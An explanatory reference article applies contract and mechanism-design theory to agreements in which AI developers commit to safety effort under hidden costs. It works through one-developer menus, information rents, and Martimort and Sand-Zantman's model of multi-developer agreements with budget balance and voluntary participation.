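# Incentive contracts for shared AI safety standards under private information

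## The problem and the one-developer contract

An incentive contract for AI safety is an agreement in which an AI developer commits to a stated amount of safety work or restraint in exchange for something of value. The other party, here called "the regulator", may be a government, a group of governments or an industry body. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies such agreements, is mostly about cases in which one side knows something the other side wants to know. Economists developed it mainly for polluting factories, regulated monopolies and suppliers. In the AI version, safety effort takes the place of cleaner air or cheaper electricity, though the theory fits AI better in some respects than in others.

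Safety effort (e) is the observable amount of safety work or restraint that a developer undertakes, such as testing a model before release, protecting it against theft or delaying a launch. Much of the benefit goes to rivals and bystanders, who are spared accidents without paying to prevent them. The spillover share (1 − α) is the part of the benefit from one developer's safety effort that goes to everyone, while the part α stays with the developer. A self-interested developer weighs only α against the full cost, so it makes too little effort. The no-agreement outcome, which the climate literature calls business as usual, is what developers do when each follows its own interest.

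Developers differ, and each knows its own position better than the regulator does, so the regulator cannot simply work out the right level of safety once and require it of everybody. A developer's type (θ) is a privately known number that measures either how cheaply it provides safety or how much it values safety.

The most obvious cost is that of the safety measures themselves, in staff, computing power and time. Another is the profit that a developer gives up by holding back a capability. Only the developer knows what customers had offered to pay, but the lost profit still counts as a cost in a safety contract (an opportunity cost), because a developer wants compensation for lost sales just as it does for wages. A developer also places a value on avoided harm, which depends on how much it would itself lose in an accident and how much it cares about the losses of others. This value counts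 as a benefit, while the contract below deals with costs.

### One standard, one price, or a question

A single developer's safety level s is worth 4s to the regulator and costs the developer ks²/2. The developer's type k is 1 if it finds safety cheap and 2 if it finds safety costly, and the regulator considers the two equally likely. (If θ measures cheapness, θ = 1/k.) For simplicity, the whole benefit goes to others, so the developer's share α is zero and a developer left alone provides no safety. If α were 1/4, the developer would gain 1 from each unit of safety and would raise s until its marginal cost reached 1, at s = 1 for the cheap type and s = 0.5 for the costly type.

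At safety level s, one more unit of safety costs the developer ks. Total welfare, 4s − ks²/2, is greatest where this extra cost reaches 4, which gives a level of 4 for the cheap type and 2 for the costly type. These levels are the first best, the outcome that maximises total welfare when nothing is hidden. A regulator who could see k would ask for these levels and pay exactly what they cost, 8 and 4. It would keep 16 − 8 = 8 from a cheap developer and 8 − 4 = 4 from a costly one, an average of 6.

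Now suppose the regulator cannot see k and sets the same standard, say 3, for every developer. This is too lax for the low-cost developer, because one more unit would cost it only 3 and is worth 4. It is too strict for the high-cost developer, whose last unit costs 6, more than it is worth. Raising or lowering the standard would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

Paying by the unit mends both. At a price of 4 the cheap developer stops at 4 and the costly developer stops at 2, although the regulator knows nothing about k. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when a price does better than an ordered quantity, given that the regulator has to fix one or the other before it learns the cost. To a close approximation the advantage of the price is

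Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit, C″ is how steeply that cost rises, and B″ (zero or negative) is how steeply the benefit of one more unit falls. In the example the benefit is a straight line, so B″ is zero and a price works better than an order. An order works better when the benefit curve bends sharply, because a slightly wrong price can leave the level well short of the point that matters. Weitzman's illustrations include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. The second is fairly close to protecting an AI model against a capable thief, so his formula favours a fixed requirement for that kind of safety work.

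He also noted that a regulator can pay by the unit only if it can measure units, and often it can only run a pass-or-fail check. For example, it is hard to measure what seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can see whether the mine has adopted a given technology. Much AI safety work is probably also hard to measure but possible to check.

A price of 4 is also expensive for the regulator, who pays out the entire benefit, 16 or 8, and nets nothing. Weitzman's criterion is benefits minus costs, so it doesn't depend on who ends up with the money. If that does matter, the regulator's best plain unit price is 2, which yields levels of 2 and 1 and nets the regulator 3 on average.

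A developer that expects compensation has an incentive to exaggerate its costs, so the regulator cannot simply ask for its type. Kwerel (1977), in *To Tell the Truth*, designed a scheme for polluting firms that removes this incentive. The regulator issues a fixed number of tradable pollution licences and pays a subsidy on any licences that a firm holds beyond its emissions. It calculates both the number of licences and the subsidy from the firms' own cost reports. A firm then does best by reporting truthfully if it expects the others to do so. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, pointed out that the scheme needs a competitive market in licences, and therefore many firms. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so the scheme suits them poorly.

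Their own scheme does not need such a market. Each firm pays a tax equal to the damage from all pollution plus the other firms' costs, adjusted by an amount that the firm cannot influence. With its own cost added, each firm minimises the same total as the regulator. A false report could only move that total away from its minimum, so each firm does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report. The scheme reaches the first best. As Dasgupta and his co-authors noted, neither it nor Kwerel's scheme has budget balance, the condition that payments among the parties need no outside money.

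*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) made the subsidy and the requirement that the firm not make a loss central to the problem. The regulator sets a monopoly's price and subsidy according to the cost the firm reports. It maximises a weighted sum of consumers' gains and the firm's profit, while ensuring that the firm makes no loss and cannot gain by misreporting its cost. The contract for a safety developer has the same structure.

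### The revelation principle

A regulator might hold several rounds of talks, demand audited forecasts, run an auction or offer a hundred options. The revelation principle simplifies the search for the best contract. Whatever the regulator can achieve with any such procedure, it can also achieve by asking the developer for its type and applying a rule, announced beforehand, under which the developer does best by answering honestly.

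To prove this, suppose that in some procedure a cheap developer does best by sending one message and a costly developer by sending another. We can replace it with a procedure that asks the developer its type and then sends, on its behalf, the message that the type it names would have chosen. A developer that lies gets the result of the other type's message. It could have sent that message in the old procedure but preferred its own, so it tells the truth, and the outcome is the same as before.

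The regulator therefore never needs more options than there are types, as Laffont and Martimort (2001) explain in *The Theory of Incentives I*. In the example it needs two. Each option pairs a safety level with a payment. The list of options is called a menu, and every developer chooses from the same menu. Choosing an option takes the place of reporting a type, so no developer has to declare that it is the "costly" type.

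Gibbard proved a version of the principle in 1973 while studying voting, and others, among them Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, and Myerson, extended it in 1979. The name appeared in Baron and Myerson's paper. The question-and-answer form is a tool for calculation. An analyst finds the best rule in this artificial form, then translates it back into something an agency could run. The form does not describe real institutions, according to the popular account of the research behind the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics.

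### Building the menu

The level and payment meant for the cheap developer (k = 1) are s₁ and t₁, and those meant for the costly developer (k = 2) are s₂ and t₂. A menu that copies the first best offers a level of 4 for a payment of 8, or a level of 2 for a payment of 4. This menu does not separate the two types, because a cheap developer that takes the second option spends 2, receives 4 and keeps 2, whereas the first option leaves it with nothing. Both types therefore take the second option, so the menu has the same effect as a uniform standard of 2, and the regulator nets 8 − 4 = 4 whichever type it faces.

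A workable menu has to meet two kinds of condition. The participation constraint is the condition that signing is at least as good for a developer as refusing. What refusing is worth depends on the fallback, which is what everyone does if a developer refuses to sign. Here the fallback is that nothing happens and the developer gets zero. Incentive compatibility is the condition that each type prefers the option meant for it. With two types that makes four inequalities:

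- The cheap developer signs: t₁ − s₁²/2 ≥ 0.
- The costly developer signs: t₂ − s₂² ≥ 0.
- The cheap developer keeps to its own option: t₁ − s₁²/2 ≥ t₂ − s₂²/2.
- The costly developer keeps to its own option: t₂ − s₂² ≥ t₁ − s₁².

Only two of the four inequalities shape the answer. Georgiadis's lecture notes on regulation, *Module 3*, show why for a similar menu. If the costly developer breaks even on its option, the cheap developer would profit from that option, since it can deliver the same level for less. So if the costly developer signs and the cheap developer does not prefer the costly developer's option to its own, the cheap developer signs too, and the first inequality holds automatically. The second must hold with equality. If the costly developer made a profit, the regulator could cut both payments equally without changing either developer's choice. The third must also hold with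 equality, or the regulator could cut t₁ alone. The fourth can be checked at the end.

The second inequality gives t₂ = s₂², so the costly developer breaks even. Substituting this into the third gives the cheap developer a profit of s₂² − s₂²/2 = s₂²/2. This profit is its information rent, the gain a developer makes because its type is hidden. The rent equals what the cheap developer could earn by posing as the costly type, so it depends only on s₂, the level asked of the costly developer, and not on s₁, the level asked of the cheap one.

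Suppose the regulator keeps the first-best levels of 4 and 2 and pays the cheap developer enough to report its costs honestly. This requires a rent of 2²/2 = 2, so the cheap developer receives 10 against costs of 8. The regulator nets 6 from a cheap developer and 4 from a costly one, for an average of 5.

It can do better by asking a little less of the costly developer. Lower s₂ from 2 to 1.9. The regulator's gain from a costly developer slips from 4 to 3.99, a negligible loss, because near the best level one unit of safety costs about what it is worth. Meanwhile the rent of the cheap developer drops from 2 to about 1.8. The regulator gives up 0.01 in one case and saves nearly 0.2 in the other, and the cases are equally likely. Further cuts lose more and save less, and the regulator should stop when the two are equal:

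4 − 2s₂ = s₂, so s₂ = 4/3, or about 1.33.

The left side is the net value lost when a costly developer does one unit less, and the right side is the rent saved on a cheap one. The payment to the costly developer is (4/3)² = 1.78, and the cheap developer's rent is 0.89. The cheap developer's level stays at 4, for a payment of 8 + 0.89 = 8.89. Changing that level would lose value without reducing anyone's rent, because no developer is tempted to pose as cheap.

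The fourth inequality holds by a wide margin, because a costly developer that took the larger option would spend 16 to receive 8.89. The regulator nets 7.11 from a cheap developer and 3.56 from a costly one, for an average of 5.33. This is the second best, the best outcome the regulator can achieve when types are hidden.

| What the regulator offers | Cheap developer | Costly developer | Cheap developer's rent | Regulator's average net |
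|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best, types visible | 4 for 8 | 2 for 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Best menu, types hidden | 4 for 8.89 | 1.33 for 1.78 | 0.89 | 5.33 |
| First-best levels, types hidden | 4 for 10 | 2 for 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Best single standard that both accept | 2 for 4 | 2 for 4 | 2 | 4 |
| One option for the cheap type only | 4 for 8 | refuses | 0 | 4 |

Hidden information reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.67 on average. Two thirds of that loss goes to the low-cost developer as rent. The remaining 0.22 is the value of useful safety work that the regulator chose not to buy from a high-cost developer, and no one receives it.

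### What the answer depends on

The size of the cut to the costly developer's level depends on what share of developers the regulator believes are cheap. If the share is nine in ten, the best s₂ falls to 0.36, because the regulator would pay the rent nine times out of ten and lose safety only once. If it is one in ten, the best s₂ is 1.89, nearly the first best. This is awkward for a safety regulator, because a confident belief that safety is cheap for most developers leads it to offer a menu under which a costly developer does almost nothing.

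Sometimes the regulator does best to leave the costly type unregulated. Laffont and Martimort show that this is never optimal when the first units of safety are extremely valuable and refusing is worth nothing to the developer, but it can be when the developer has something to lose by signing. Suppose that staying outside the contract is worth 3 to either type, perhaps because signing would forfeit a product line. The regulator must then add 3 to each payment, and the two-option menu nets 2.33. A single option aimed at the cheap developer nets 2.5, so the regulator leaves the costly developer unregulated. The single option becomes better once refusal is worth more than 2.67. Profit that falls gradually as safety rises therefore belongs in k, while profit lost on signing raises the payment needed to get the developer to sign.

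The value of s₂ also depends on how much weight the regulator gives to the developer's profit, which the example sets at zero. If the regulator values each unit of profit at half a unit of its own money, s₂ rises to 1.6. If it values profit in full, payments are only a transfer, rent does no harm and s₂ returns to 2. The case for asking less of high-cost developers therefore rests on the regulator's reluctance to spend public money. A government that thought the stakes of AI safety were very high and the sums small might reasonably ignore most of that case.

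Many regulators cannot make payments. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) removes the payments from Baron and Myerson's model and finds conditions under which the best policy is a simple cap on the monopoly's price. Under other conditions, it can be best to exclude firms with high costs. The safety example suggests why simple rules reappear without payments. If developers receive the same reward at every safety level, they all choose the lowest level on the menu, so the menu has the same effect as a floor. To separate the types without cash, a regulator would need another reward that it can vary in amount, such as faster approval or wider permission to sell.

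A more serious difficulty arises if the developers for whom safety is costly also have the most dangerous systems. This is plausible, since more capable models may be both harder to secure and worse to lose. Suppose safety is worth 16 per unit at the costly developer and still 4 at the cheap one. The first best is then 8 for the costly developer and 4 for the cheap one. No menu can deliver that, because adding the two incentive-compatibility conditions gives s₁ ≥ s₂, which means the cheap developer must do at least as much as the costly one. The best available menu sets both at 5, so a uniform standard, often defended as simple or fair, is also the best design here. Laffont and Martimort call this non-responsiveness. Weitzman's comparison also favors this approach, because ordering a quantity becomes more attractive relative to setting a price when high costs and high benefits go together.

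The menu works only if the regulator can commit not to renegotiate. Once a developer has picked the smaller option, everybody knows that it has high costs, and both sides could gain by raising the level from 1.33 to 2 and sharing the extra 0.44 of value. If low-cost developers expect this renegotiation, they will also pick the smaller option and wait, because doing so would bring them at least 2, compared with 0.89 for choosing honestly. The regulator must therefore be trusted to forgo a known improvement, which is a lot to ask of a public body responsible for safety.

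### Hidden types and hidden actions

So far, the developer's type has been hidden and the safety level observable. The opposite case, with a known type and a hidden safety level, is just as common. Laffont and Martimort distinguish hidden knowledge, where the agent knows its cost or valuation and the other party does not, from hidden action, where the agent does something the other party cannot see. The older names, from insurance, are adverse selection and moral hazard. The textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* separates them by timing. A hidden type exists before anyone signs, whereas with hidden action the parties are equally informed when they sign and one of them then acts unobserved.

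The remedies differ as well. The regulator can learn a hidden type by offering options and observing the choice, but it cannot observe a hidden action, so payment has to depend on results. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give an example with three actions that cost the agent 0, 1 and 2, and results worth 0, 1 or 7 to the payer. The cheapest action always yields 0. The middle one yields 1 or 7 with equal chance, and the most expensive yields 7 five times in six and 1 otherwise. The best contract pays 3 if the result is 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent then expects to be paid 2.5 for the expensive action, which is just enough to make it willing to take it, and the payer expects to keep 3.5. The payer cannot simply pay for the expensive action, because a result of 1 may mean that the agent took it and was unlucky or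 that the agent chose the middle action instead. Dütting and colleagues warn that such contracts can be opaque and sensitive to small errors in the assumed probabilities.

Results-based pay suits AI safety badly when the desired result is that a rare disaster does not happen, because a year without one is weak evidence of how hard the developer tried. Defining safety effort as observable work assumes this problem away, which is a strong simplification. A regulator may see that a developer ran a test for dangerous capabilities without seeing whether its staff looked hard for them. Inspection and testing can make more of the developer's effort observable. Laffont and Martimort use the term nonverifiability for a further case, in which the regulator and developer both know what happened but neither could prove it to a court.

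Both problems often occur together in real contracts. In Laffont and Tirole's 1986 model, which Georgiadis sets out in his notes, the regulator can audit a firm's costs but cannot tell how much they reflect hard circumstances and how much a lack of effort to reduce them. An agency reviewing a developer's large safety bill would be in much the same position. The familiar solution is to give the firm with favourable circumstances full incentives to economise plus a rent, and to give the firm with unfavourable circumstances weaker incentives, so that the first firm has less to gain from imitating the second.

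It is unclear whether anyone would use such a menu. *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that when types and actions are both hidden, a single contract can do worse than a menu by a factor that grows with the number of possible actions. It also cites Bajari and Tadelis on the construction industry, where menus seem not to be used and nearly all contracts are variants of a fixed price or of cost plus a fee. Builders differ in their costs at least as much as software companies do, and their clients have had a long time to try menus. In the two-type example, a single standard that both types accept gives the regulator a quarter less than the best menu would, assuming the regulator knows both possible values of k and the probability of each.

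## One agreement for many developers with hidden costs

The two-type example had one developer and a regulator with money to spend. When one agreement covers several developers, there may be no outside money, so the others have to fund any payment a developer receives for its safety effort. Safety effort also has spillovers, which give each developer a reason to stay out and let the others sign.

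Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2013), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements*, model countries that cut emissions under hidden costs, voluntary participation and a budget without outside money. Here developers replace countries and safety effort replaces emission cuts. Martimort and Sand-Zantman do not make this substitution, and it fits some parts of the model badly. The proofs and numerical examples discussed here come from their 2013 working paper, which a journal article with the same title later replaced (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2016).

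### Payoffs and constraints

A developer that makes effort e has the payoff

U = t + αe + (1 − α)E − e²/(2θ)

The developer receives the payment t from the agreement, or pays in if t is negative. The term αe is the developer's own share of the benefit from its effort. E is the average effort of all developers, so (1 − α)E is what each gains from everyone's effort. The last term is the cost. A developer with θ = 2 makes any given effort at half the cost of a developer with θ = 1.

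Martimort and Sand-Zantman include opportunity and political costs in θ, as well as technical costs. They note that good estimates exist for the technical costs of cutting pollution, but that much less information is available on the political costs. Information on an AI developer's lost sales is probably limited too.

The model has so many small developers that no single one noticeably moves the average E. Each developer's θ is drawn independently from a distribution that everybody knows, so the average is predictable even though individual types are hidden. Effort is visible. Because all developers choose from the same menu, the model also covers the case where nothing is hidden but the regulator must offer every firm the same terms for legal or political reasons.

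Without an agreement, a developer takes E as given and raises its effort until the cost of one more unit, e/θ, equals its own share of the benefit, α. The no-agreement outcome is therefore

e = αθ

To find the first best, average the payoffs over all developers. The payments cancel, and the two benefit terms add up to average effort. Total welfare is then the average of e − e²/(2θ), which is greatest at

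e = θ

With α = 0.65, for example, every developer left to itself makes 65% of the effort that would be best for all. Its payoff in that case is

U₀(θ) = α²θ/2 + α(1 − α)m

where m is the mean of θ. The first part is what the developer gains from its own effort, net of cost, and the second is what it gains from everybody else's.

An agreement has to satisfy three conditions. For incentive compatibility, consider a developer of type θ that picks the option meant for a slightly less efficient type, θ − dθ. It makes the same effort as that type for the same payment, but its costs are lower by about e²/(2θ²) times dθ. To stop developers from doing this, the agreement must let payoffs rise with θ at exactly that rate:

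U′(θ) = e²/(2θ²)

This is the information rent of the two-type menu, extended to a continuous range of types. As in that menu, the effort required of a developer must not fall as θ rises.

Budget balance requires that the payments average zero or less, so the developers' average payoff cannot exceed the average of e − e²/(2θ).

Martimort and Sand-Zantman mostly assume that if any one party refuses to sign, the whole agreement dissolves and everyone goes back to e = αθ. A party of type θ then gets U₀(θ) by refusing, so the participation constraint requires that each type get at least that much from signing. Other assumptions about what follows a refusal, such as the remaining signatories carrying on without the party that refused, give very different results.

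The regulator maximises the average payoff of all developers, so it values their profit in full. Rent did no harm to such a regulator in the one-developer contract, but it is a problem here because the developers who finance it are free to refuse.

### When the first best is attainable

Suppose the agreement asks every developer for first-best effort, e = θ. The rent condition then gives U′ = 1/2, so each extra unit of θ must bring half a unit of extra payoff. Write θmin for the lowest type. The average developer gets (m − θmin)/2 more than the least efficient one. The average welfare available is m/2. Subtracting, the agreement can afford to give the least efficient developer θmin/2 and no more. That developer signs if

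θmin/2 ≥ α²θmin/2 + α(1 − α)m

Moving the α² term to the left and dividing both sides by (1 − α)/2 gives (1 + α)θmin ≥ 2αm, or

α ≤ θmin/(2m − θmin)

If the least efficient developer signs, every other developer signs too, because the payoff from signing rises with θ at a rate of 1/2, while the payoff from refusing rises at a rate of only α²/2.

If θ is uniform between 1 and 2, then m = 1.5 and the threshold for α is 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5. At α = 0.4, the least efficient developer gets 0.5 from the first-best agreement and 0.44 from refusing, so it signs. At α = 0.65, refusing is worth 0.5525, so it does not sign.

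For any uniform distribution, the threshold is the lowest θ divided by the highest. If safety costs differ by a factor of two among developers, the first best is attainable as long as the developer that makes the effort keeps no more than half of the benefit, and if they differ by a factor of ten, the limit is a tenth. The threshold does not depend on how large the benefit of safety is, because doubling the benefit to everyone has the same effect as doubling every θ, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

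A larger private share of the benefit, α, makes efficiency harder to reach. It reduces the compensation that developers need for doing more, but it also improves the no-agreement outcome. Developers then gain less from an agreement, which leaves less money to pay the rents. Past the threshold, the gains no longer cover the rents. Martimort points out in *Désaccords ou des accords...?*, his lecture slides for the Collège de France, that hidden information alone does not always rule out efficiency. The difficulty arises when participation is also voluntary and the budget has to balance.

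### Trading safety duties

Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2012) show in a companion paper, *Solving the Global Warming Problem*, that a fairly simple institution achieves the first best below the threshold. The regulator requires the same effort from every developer, equal to the mean m, and lets those that do more sell the surplus to those that do less. At a price p, a developer earns α + p on each unit of effort, so it chooses e = (α + p)θ. The market clears when average effort equals m, which happens at p = 1 − α. Every developer then chooses e = θ, without the regulator knowing anybody's type.

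A less efficient developer has to buy (m − θ) units at that price. In the uniform example with α = 0.65, a developer with θ = 1 owes 1.5 units, makes 1 and buys the remaining half unit for 0.175, which pushes it below its no-agreement payoff.

The regulator cannot tell which developers have high costs, so it cannot simply give those developers smaller duties. It could instead base duties on past conduct, as climate policy often does with past emissions. The companion paper warns that past emissions may be a poor guide to future costs and that countries might manipulate the reference point. An AI developer that expected its duty to depend on its safety record would have a reason to keep that record modest.

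Another option is to give every developer a smaller duty. In the example with α = 0.65, a tradable duty of 1.275 sells at a price of 0.20, and the least efficient developer is just willing to sign. Welfare is then 0.733, compared with 0.658 without an agreement and 0.75 at the first best, so most of the benefit remains. With α = 0.85, a smaller duty does not work, because any duty large enough to raise effort above the no-agreement outcome is too large for the least efficient developer to accept.

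Martimort claims in his slides that a market can "almost never" both give the right incentives and get every country to take part. His model supports a weaker claim, since whether a market can do both depends on α and on how much costs differ. It also depends on what happens if negotiations fail. Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2014), in *Accords environnementaux. Le marché peut-il réussir l'arbitrage entre incitations et participation ?*, discuss how the condition changes if failure leads to duties based on past conduct.

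### Shirking inside and staying out

Above the threshold, the regulator must accept less than first-best effort from some developers. Two kinds of free riding determine which ones. A developer can sign, behave as though its costs were higher than they are, and leave most of the work to the other signatories. Martimort and Sand-Zantman call this free riding at the intensive margin. A developer can also refuse to sign and hope to benefit from the others' effort without contributing, which they call free riding at the extensive margin.

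Reducing one of the two problems makes the other worse. As in the two-type menu, the regulator discourages efficient developers from shirking by requiring less of inefficient ones. Here it also charges inefficient developers a higher fee, which gives them a reason to stay out of the agreement.

The best compromise asks a developer of type θ for

e(θ) = θ / [1 + ((ζ − 1)/ζ) × (1 − F(θ))/(θf(θ))]

Here F(θ) is the share of developers less efficient than θ, and f(θ) is the density at θ. The number ζ is the value to the agreement of one more unit of outside money. If ζ is 1, money is not scarce and effort is at the first best. The scarcer money is, the further the agreement cuts effort below that level.

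The fraction (1 − F)/(θf) determines where the cuts fall. If the regulator asks developers of type θ for more effort, it has to pay more rent to everyone more efficient than they are, a share 1 − F. The effort it gains comes only from the developers at θ, who are represented by θf. The regulator made the same comparison in the two-type menu when it lowered the costly developer's level to save rent on the cheap one. For the most efficient type 1 − F is zero, so that developer makes its full first-best effort. (The formula requires the fraction to fall as θ rises, which it does for the uniform distribution and many other common ones.)

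The outcome for the least efficient developers depends on α. Just above the threshold, the distortions are weak. Every developer does more than it would without an agreement, and only the least efficient one is indifferent about signing. In the uniform example, this regime runs from α = 0.5 to about 0.726. At α = 0.65, solving the budget condition gives ζ = 1.397 and an effort of θ²/(0.716θ + 0.568).

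| Effort at α = 0.65 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| Second best | 0.78 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| First best | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The least efficient developer pays about 0.13 into the common fund, and the most efficient one receives about 0.18.

For larger α, the distortions are so strong that the formula would set the least efficient developers' effort below αθ, the effort they would make without an agreement. The regulator cannot set it that low because some developers would refuse to sign. The payoff from refusing rises with θ at the rate α²/2, and the payoff from signing rises at e²/(2θ²). These rates are equal only at e = αθ, and below that effort the payoff from signing rises more slowly. If the agreement required less than αθ from a developer that was indifferent about signing, slightly more efficient developers would therefore prefer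 to refuse. So a group of the least efficient developers makes exactly αθ. At α = 0.85, this group consists of all types below 1.425, or 43% of developers.

They also pay. Each contributes a fixed amount equal to what it gains from the others' extra effort:

(1 − α) × (average effort under the agreement − average effort without it)

At α = 0.85 the average extra effort is 0.082, so the contribution is 0.15 × 0.082, or about 0.012. A developer that refused would save this sum, but the agreement would dissolve and the developer would lose the extra effort, which is worth the same to it. It is therefore indifferent between accepting and refusing.

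Within the model, it makes sense for an agreement to charge some developers a fixed fee and let them carry on as before, even though this looks like selling exemptions. The fee raises money without changing anyone's effort, and the fund spends that money on developers who can do more at lower cost.

Under the second-best contract, the payment is constant at low levels of effort. Above that range, each additional unit of effort earns more than the one before. The most efficient developer earns 1 − α for its last unit, which is the full value of that unit to everyone else.

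### A menu of two options

A regulator would have trouble writing such a schedule, let alone defending it. Martimort and Sand-Zantman therefore approximate it with two options. Under the flat option, a developer pays a fixed fee and freely chooses its effort, which is e = αθ. Under the incentive option, it pays a larger fee but receives a subsidy of 1 − α per unit of effort, so it chooses e = θ.

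Three equations determine the fees and the type θ* at which developers switch from the flat option to the incentive option. Before fees, a developer nets θ/2 from its own effort under the incentive option and α²θ/2 under the flat one. The type at the cut-off is indifferent, so

incentive fee − flat fee = (1 − α²)θ*/2

The flat fee equals the benefit that its payers get from the extra effort of the others. Each developer above the cut-off adds θ − αθ, which gives

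flat fee = (1 − α)² × (the integral of θf(θ) from θ* to the highest type)

Lastly, the fees have to cover the subsidies.

For θ uniform on [1, 2], the solution above the efficiency threshold is θ* = 2α. At α = 0.65, the cut-off is 1.30, so 30% of developers take the flat option. The integral is (4 − 1.69)/2 = 1.155, which makes the flat fee 0.1225 × 1.155 = 0.141 and the incentive fee 0.141 + 0.375 = 0.517. The fees bring in 0.3 × 0.141 + 0.7 × 0.517 = 0.404 per developer, and the subsidies cost 0.35 × 1.155 = 0.404. Developers with θ between 1.30 and about 1.48 take the incentive option but pay in more than they get back. At α = 0.85, the cut-off is 1.70, the flat fee is 0.012 and the incentive fee is 0.248.

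The welfare figures below are this reference's own calculation from the model's formulas.

| Welfare per developer, θ uniform on [1, 2] | α = 0.65 | α = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.658 | 0.733 |
| Best tradable duty that everyone accepts | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Two options, subsidy of 1 − α | 0.729 | 0.739 |
| Two options, best subsidy | 0.737 | 0.740 |
| Second best | 0.742 | 0.741 |
| First best | 0.750 | 0.750 |

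First-best welfare is m/2, where m is the mean of θ. Without an agreement, effort is αθ and welfare is (m/2) × α(2 − α), as the companion paper also states. At α = 0.65 this is 0.75 × 0.65 × 1.35 = 0.658. Under the menu, the flat group (θ from 1 to 1.30) contributes 0.439 × 0.345 = 0.151 and the incentive group contributes 0.5 × 1.155 = 0.578, which total 0.729. Second-best welfare is the average of e − e²/(2θ), computed numerically with the effort formula above.

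The 2013 working paper gives quite different figures for second-best welfare, 0.367 for α = 0.65 and 0.380 for α = 0.85, and says that hidden information destroys half of the surplus at the lower α. These figures cannot be right for this model, because each developer signs only if it gets at least its no-agreement payoff, and those payoffs already average 0.658 and 0.733 at the two values of α.

Other figures in the α = 0.65 example are also wrong. The paper's value for ζ is correct, but the effort formula printed next to it does not follow from that value. Even with that formula, welfare would be about 0.745. The two printed fees, 0.190 and 0.565, would raise 0.45 per developer to pay for subsidies of 0.40. The errors seem to be confined to the simulations, and the threshold, the two regimes and the menu do not depend on them.

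The corrections affect how one should read the result. The working paper concludes that hidden information greatly reduces welfare, and that replacing the full schedule with a two-option menu loses little, 10.7% of welfare at α = 0.65 and under 2% at α = 0.85. With the corrected figures, the two-option menu loses even less, about 1.8% and 0.2%. But most of that welfare would exist without any agreement, so a fairer measure is the share of the possible gain that each arrangement captures.

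At α = 0.65, the full schedule achieves 91% of the possible gain from no agreement to the first best, and the two-option menu achieves 77%. At α = 0.85, the shares are 47% and 37%. Under the full schedule, hidden information therefore removes 9% of the possible gain at α = 0.65 and 53% at α = 0.85, although the possible gain is much smaller there (0.017 per developer, compared with 0.092).

Martimort and Sand-Zantman prove in the companion paper that, above the threshold, the best subsidy for a two-option menu is lower than 1 − α. A lower subsidy slightly reduces effort among the developers who take it, but it also lowers the fees, so more developers choose the incentive option. In the example with α = 0.65, the best subsidy is about 0.26 instead of 0.35, and the share of developers on the flat option falls from 30% to 12%. This recovers more than half of what the simple menu had lost relative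 to the full schedule. At this α, the tradable duty of 1.275 does slightly better than the menu with the 0.35 subsidy, so the case for a menu over a market depends on setting the right subsidy.

The two-option menu has one advantage over the full schedule. Under the schedule, developers earn different rewards for their last unit of effort, so two of them could profit by trading duties, which would undo the separation of types. Developers on the incentive option all earn the same subsidy per unit, so they have nothing to gain from such trades.

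### Do AI developers fit the model?

The assumption of very many small parties is false for the developers of the most advanced AI models. Some of the consequences are mild. With five equal developers, for example, each gets back a fifth of the spillover from its own effort. At α = 0.65, its effective share is 0.65 + 0.35/5 = 0.72, so its effort without an agreement is somewhat higher than the model implies.

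The budget is a bigger problem. It balances in the model because the average over very many independent types is certain. With five developers drawn at random from the uniform distribution, the fund of the two-option menu at α = 0.65 would typically run a surplus or deficit of about 0.05 per developer, while the average gain from the agreement is only 0.07. If all five happened to be very efficient, the fund could not pay the promised subsidies. An outsider would have to insure the fund, or each developer's payment would have to depend on what the others choose.

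Martimort and Sand-Zantman consider one large country, with a small θ, that takes the flat option. The cut-off θ* does not change. With fewer efficient countries to generate benefits, the fees fall, but there are also fewer countries to subsidise, and the two effects cancel. This is somewhat reassuring for an agreement that has to include one big, reluctant AI developer. The calculation does not cover a big developer with low safety costs, which would be the main recipient of subsidies. If it shirked, everyone's payoff would change noticeably.

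Assuming that effort is observable was reasonable for emissions, since practitioners think satellites could measure them country by country. No comparable instrument exists for AI safety work. A per-unit subsidy also makes measurement errors expensive, because at α = 0.65 a developer earns 0.35 for every unit of effort it falsely reports. The flat option needs no measurement, so poor measurement undermines only the part of the menu that produces extra safety. The model also relies on an outside agency to monitor effort and enforce payments, and someone would have to create one for AI.

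The assumption that developers' types are independent is also doubtful. AI developers use similar techniques, hire from the same pool of researchers and read each other's papers, so a discovery that makes safety cheaper for one probably makes it cheaper for the rest. When their costs move together, the fund's balance is harder to predict. But related costs also let the regulator check a developer's claims against those of its rivals, a check the model doesn't include.

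The payoff formula assumes that a developer cares only about the payment it makes or receives, not about what other developers receive. This may be roughly true of countries in a climate fund, but AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a subsidy for one company's safety work frees money that it can spend on overtaking the company that paid. Developers on the flat option are exactly indifferent about signing, so if they mind enriching a rival even slightly, they refuse and the agreement dissolves. Lower fees would keep them in, but would mean smaller subsidies and less safety. Competition authorities might also scrutinize a fund through which rivals pay each other to delay products.

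Martimort and Sand-Zantman suggest that countries could pay each other through concessions on technology transfer, debt or trade instead of cash, although they note that such concessions may waste some value and that the model ignores this. Developers could perhaps trade access to computing power or to safety research. If the giver loses more from a concession than the receiver gains, the budget condition becomes tighter and the second best moves closer to the no-agreement outcome.

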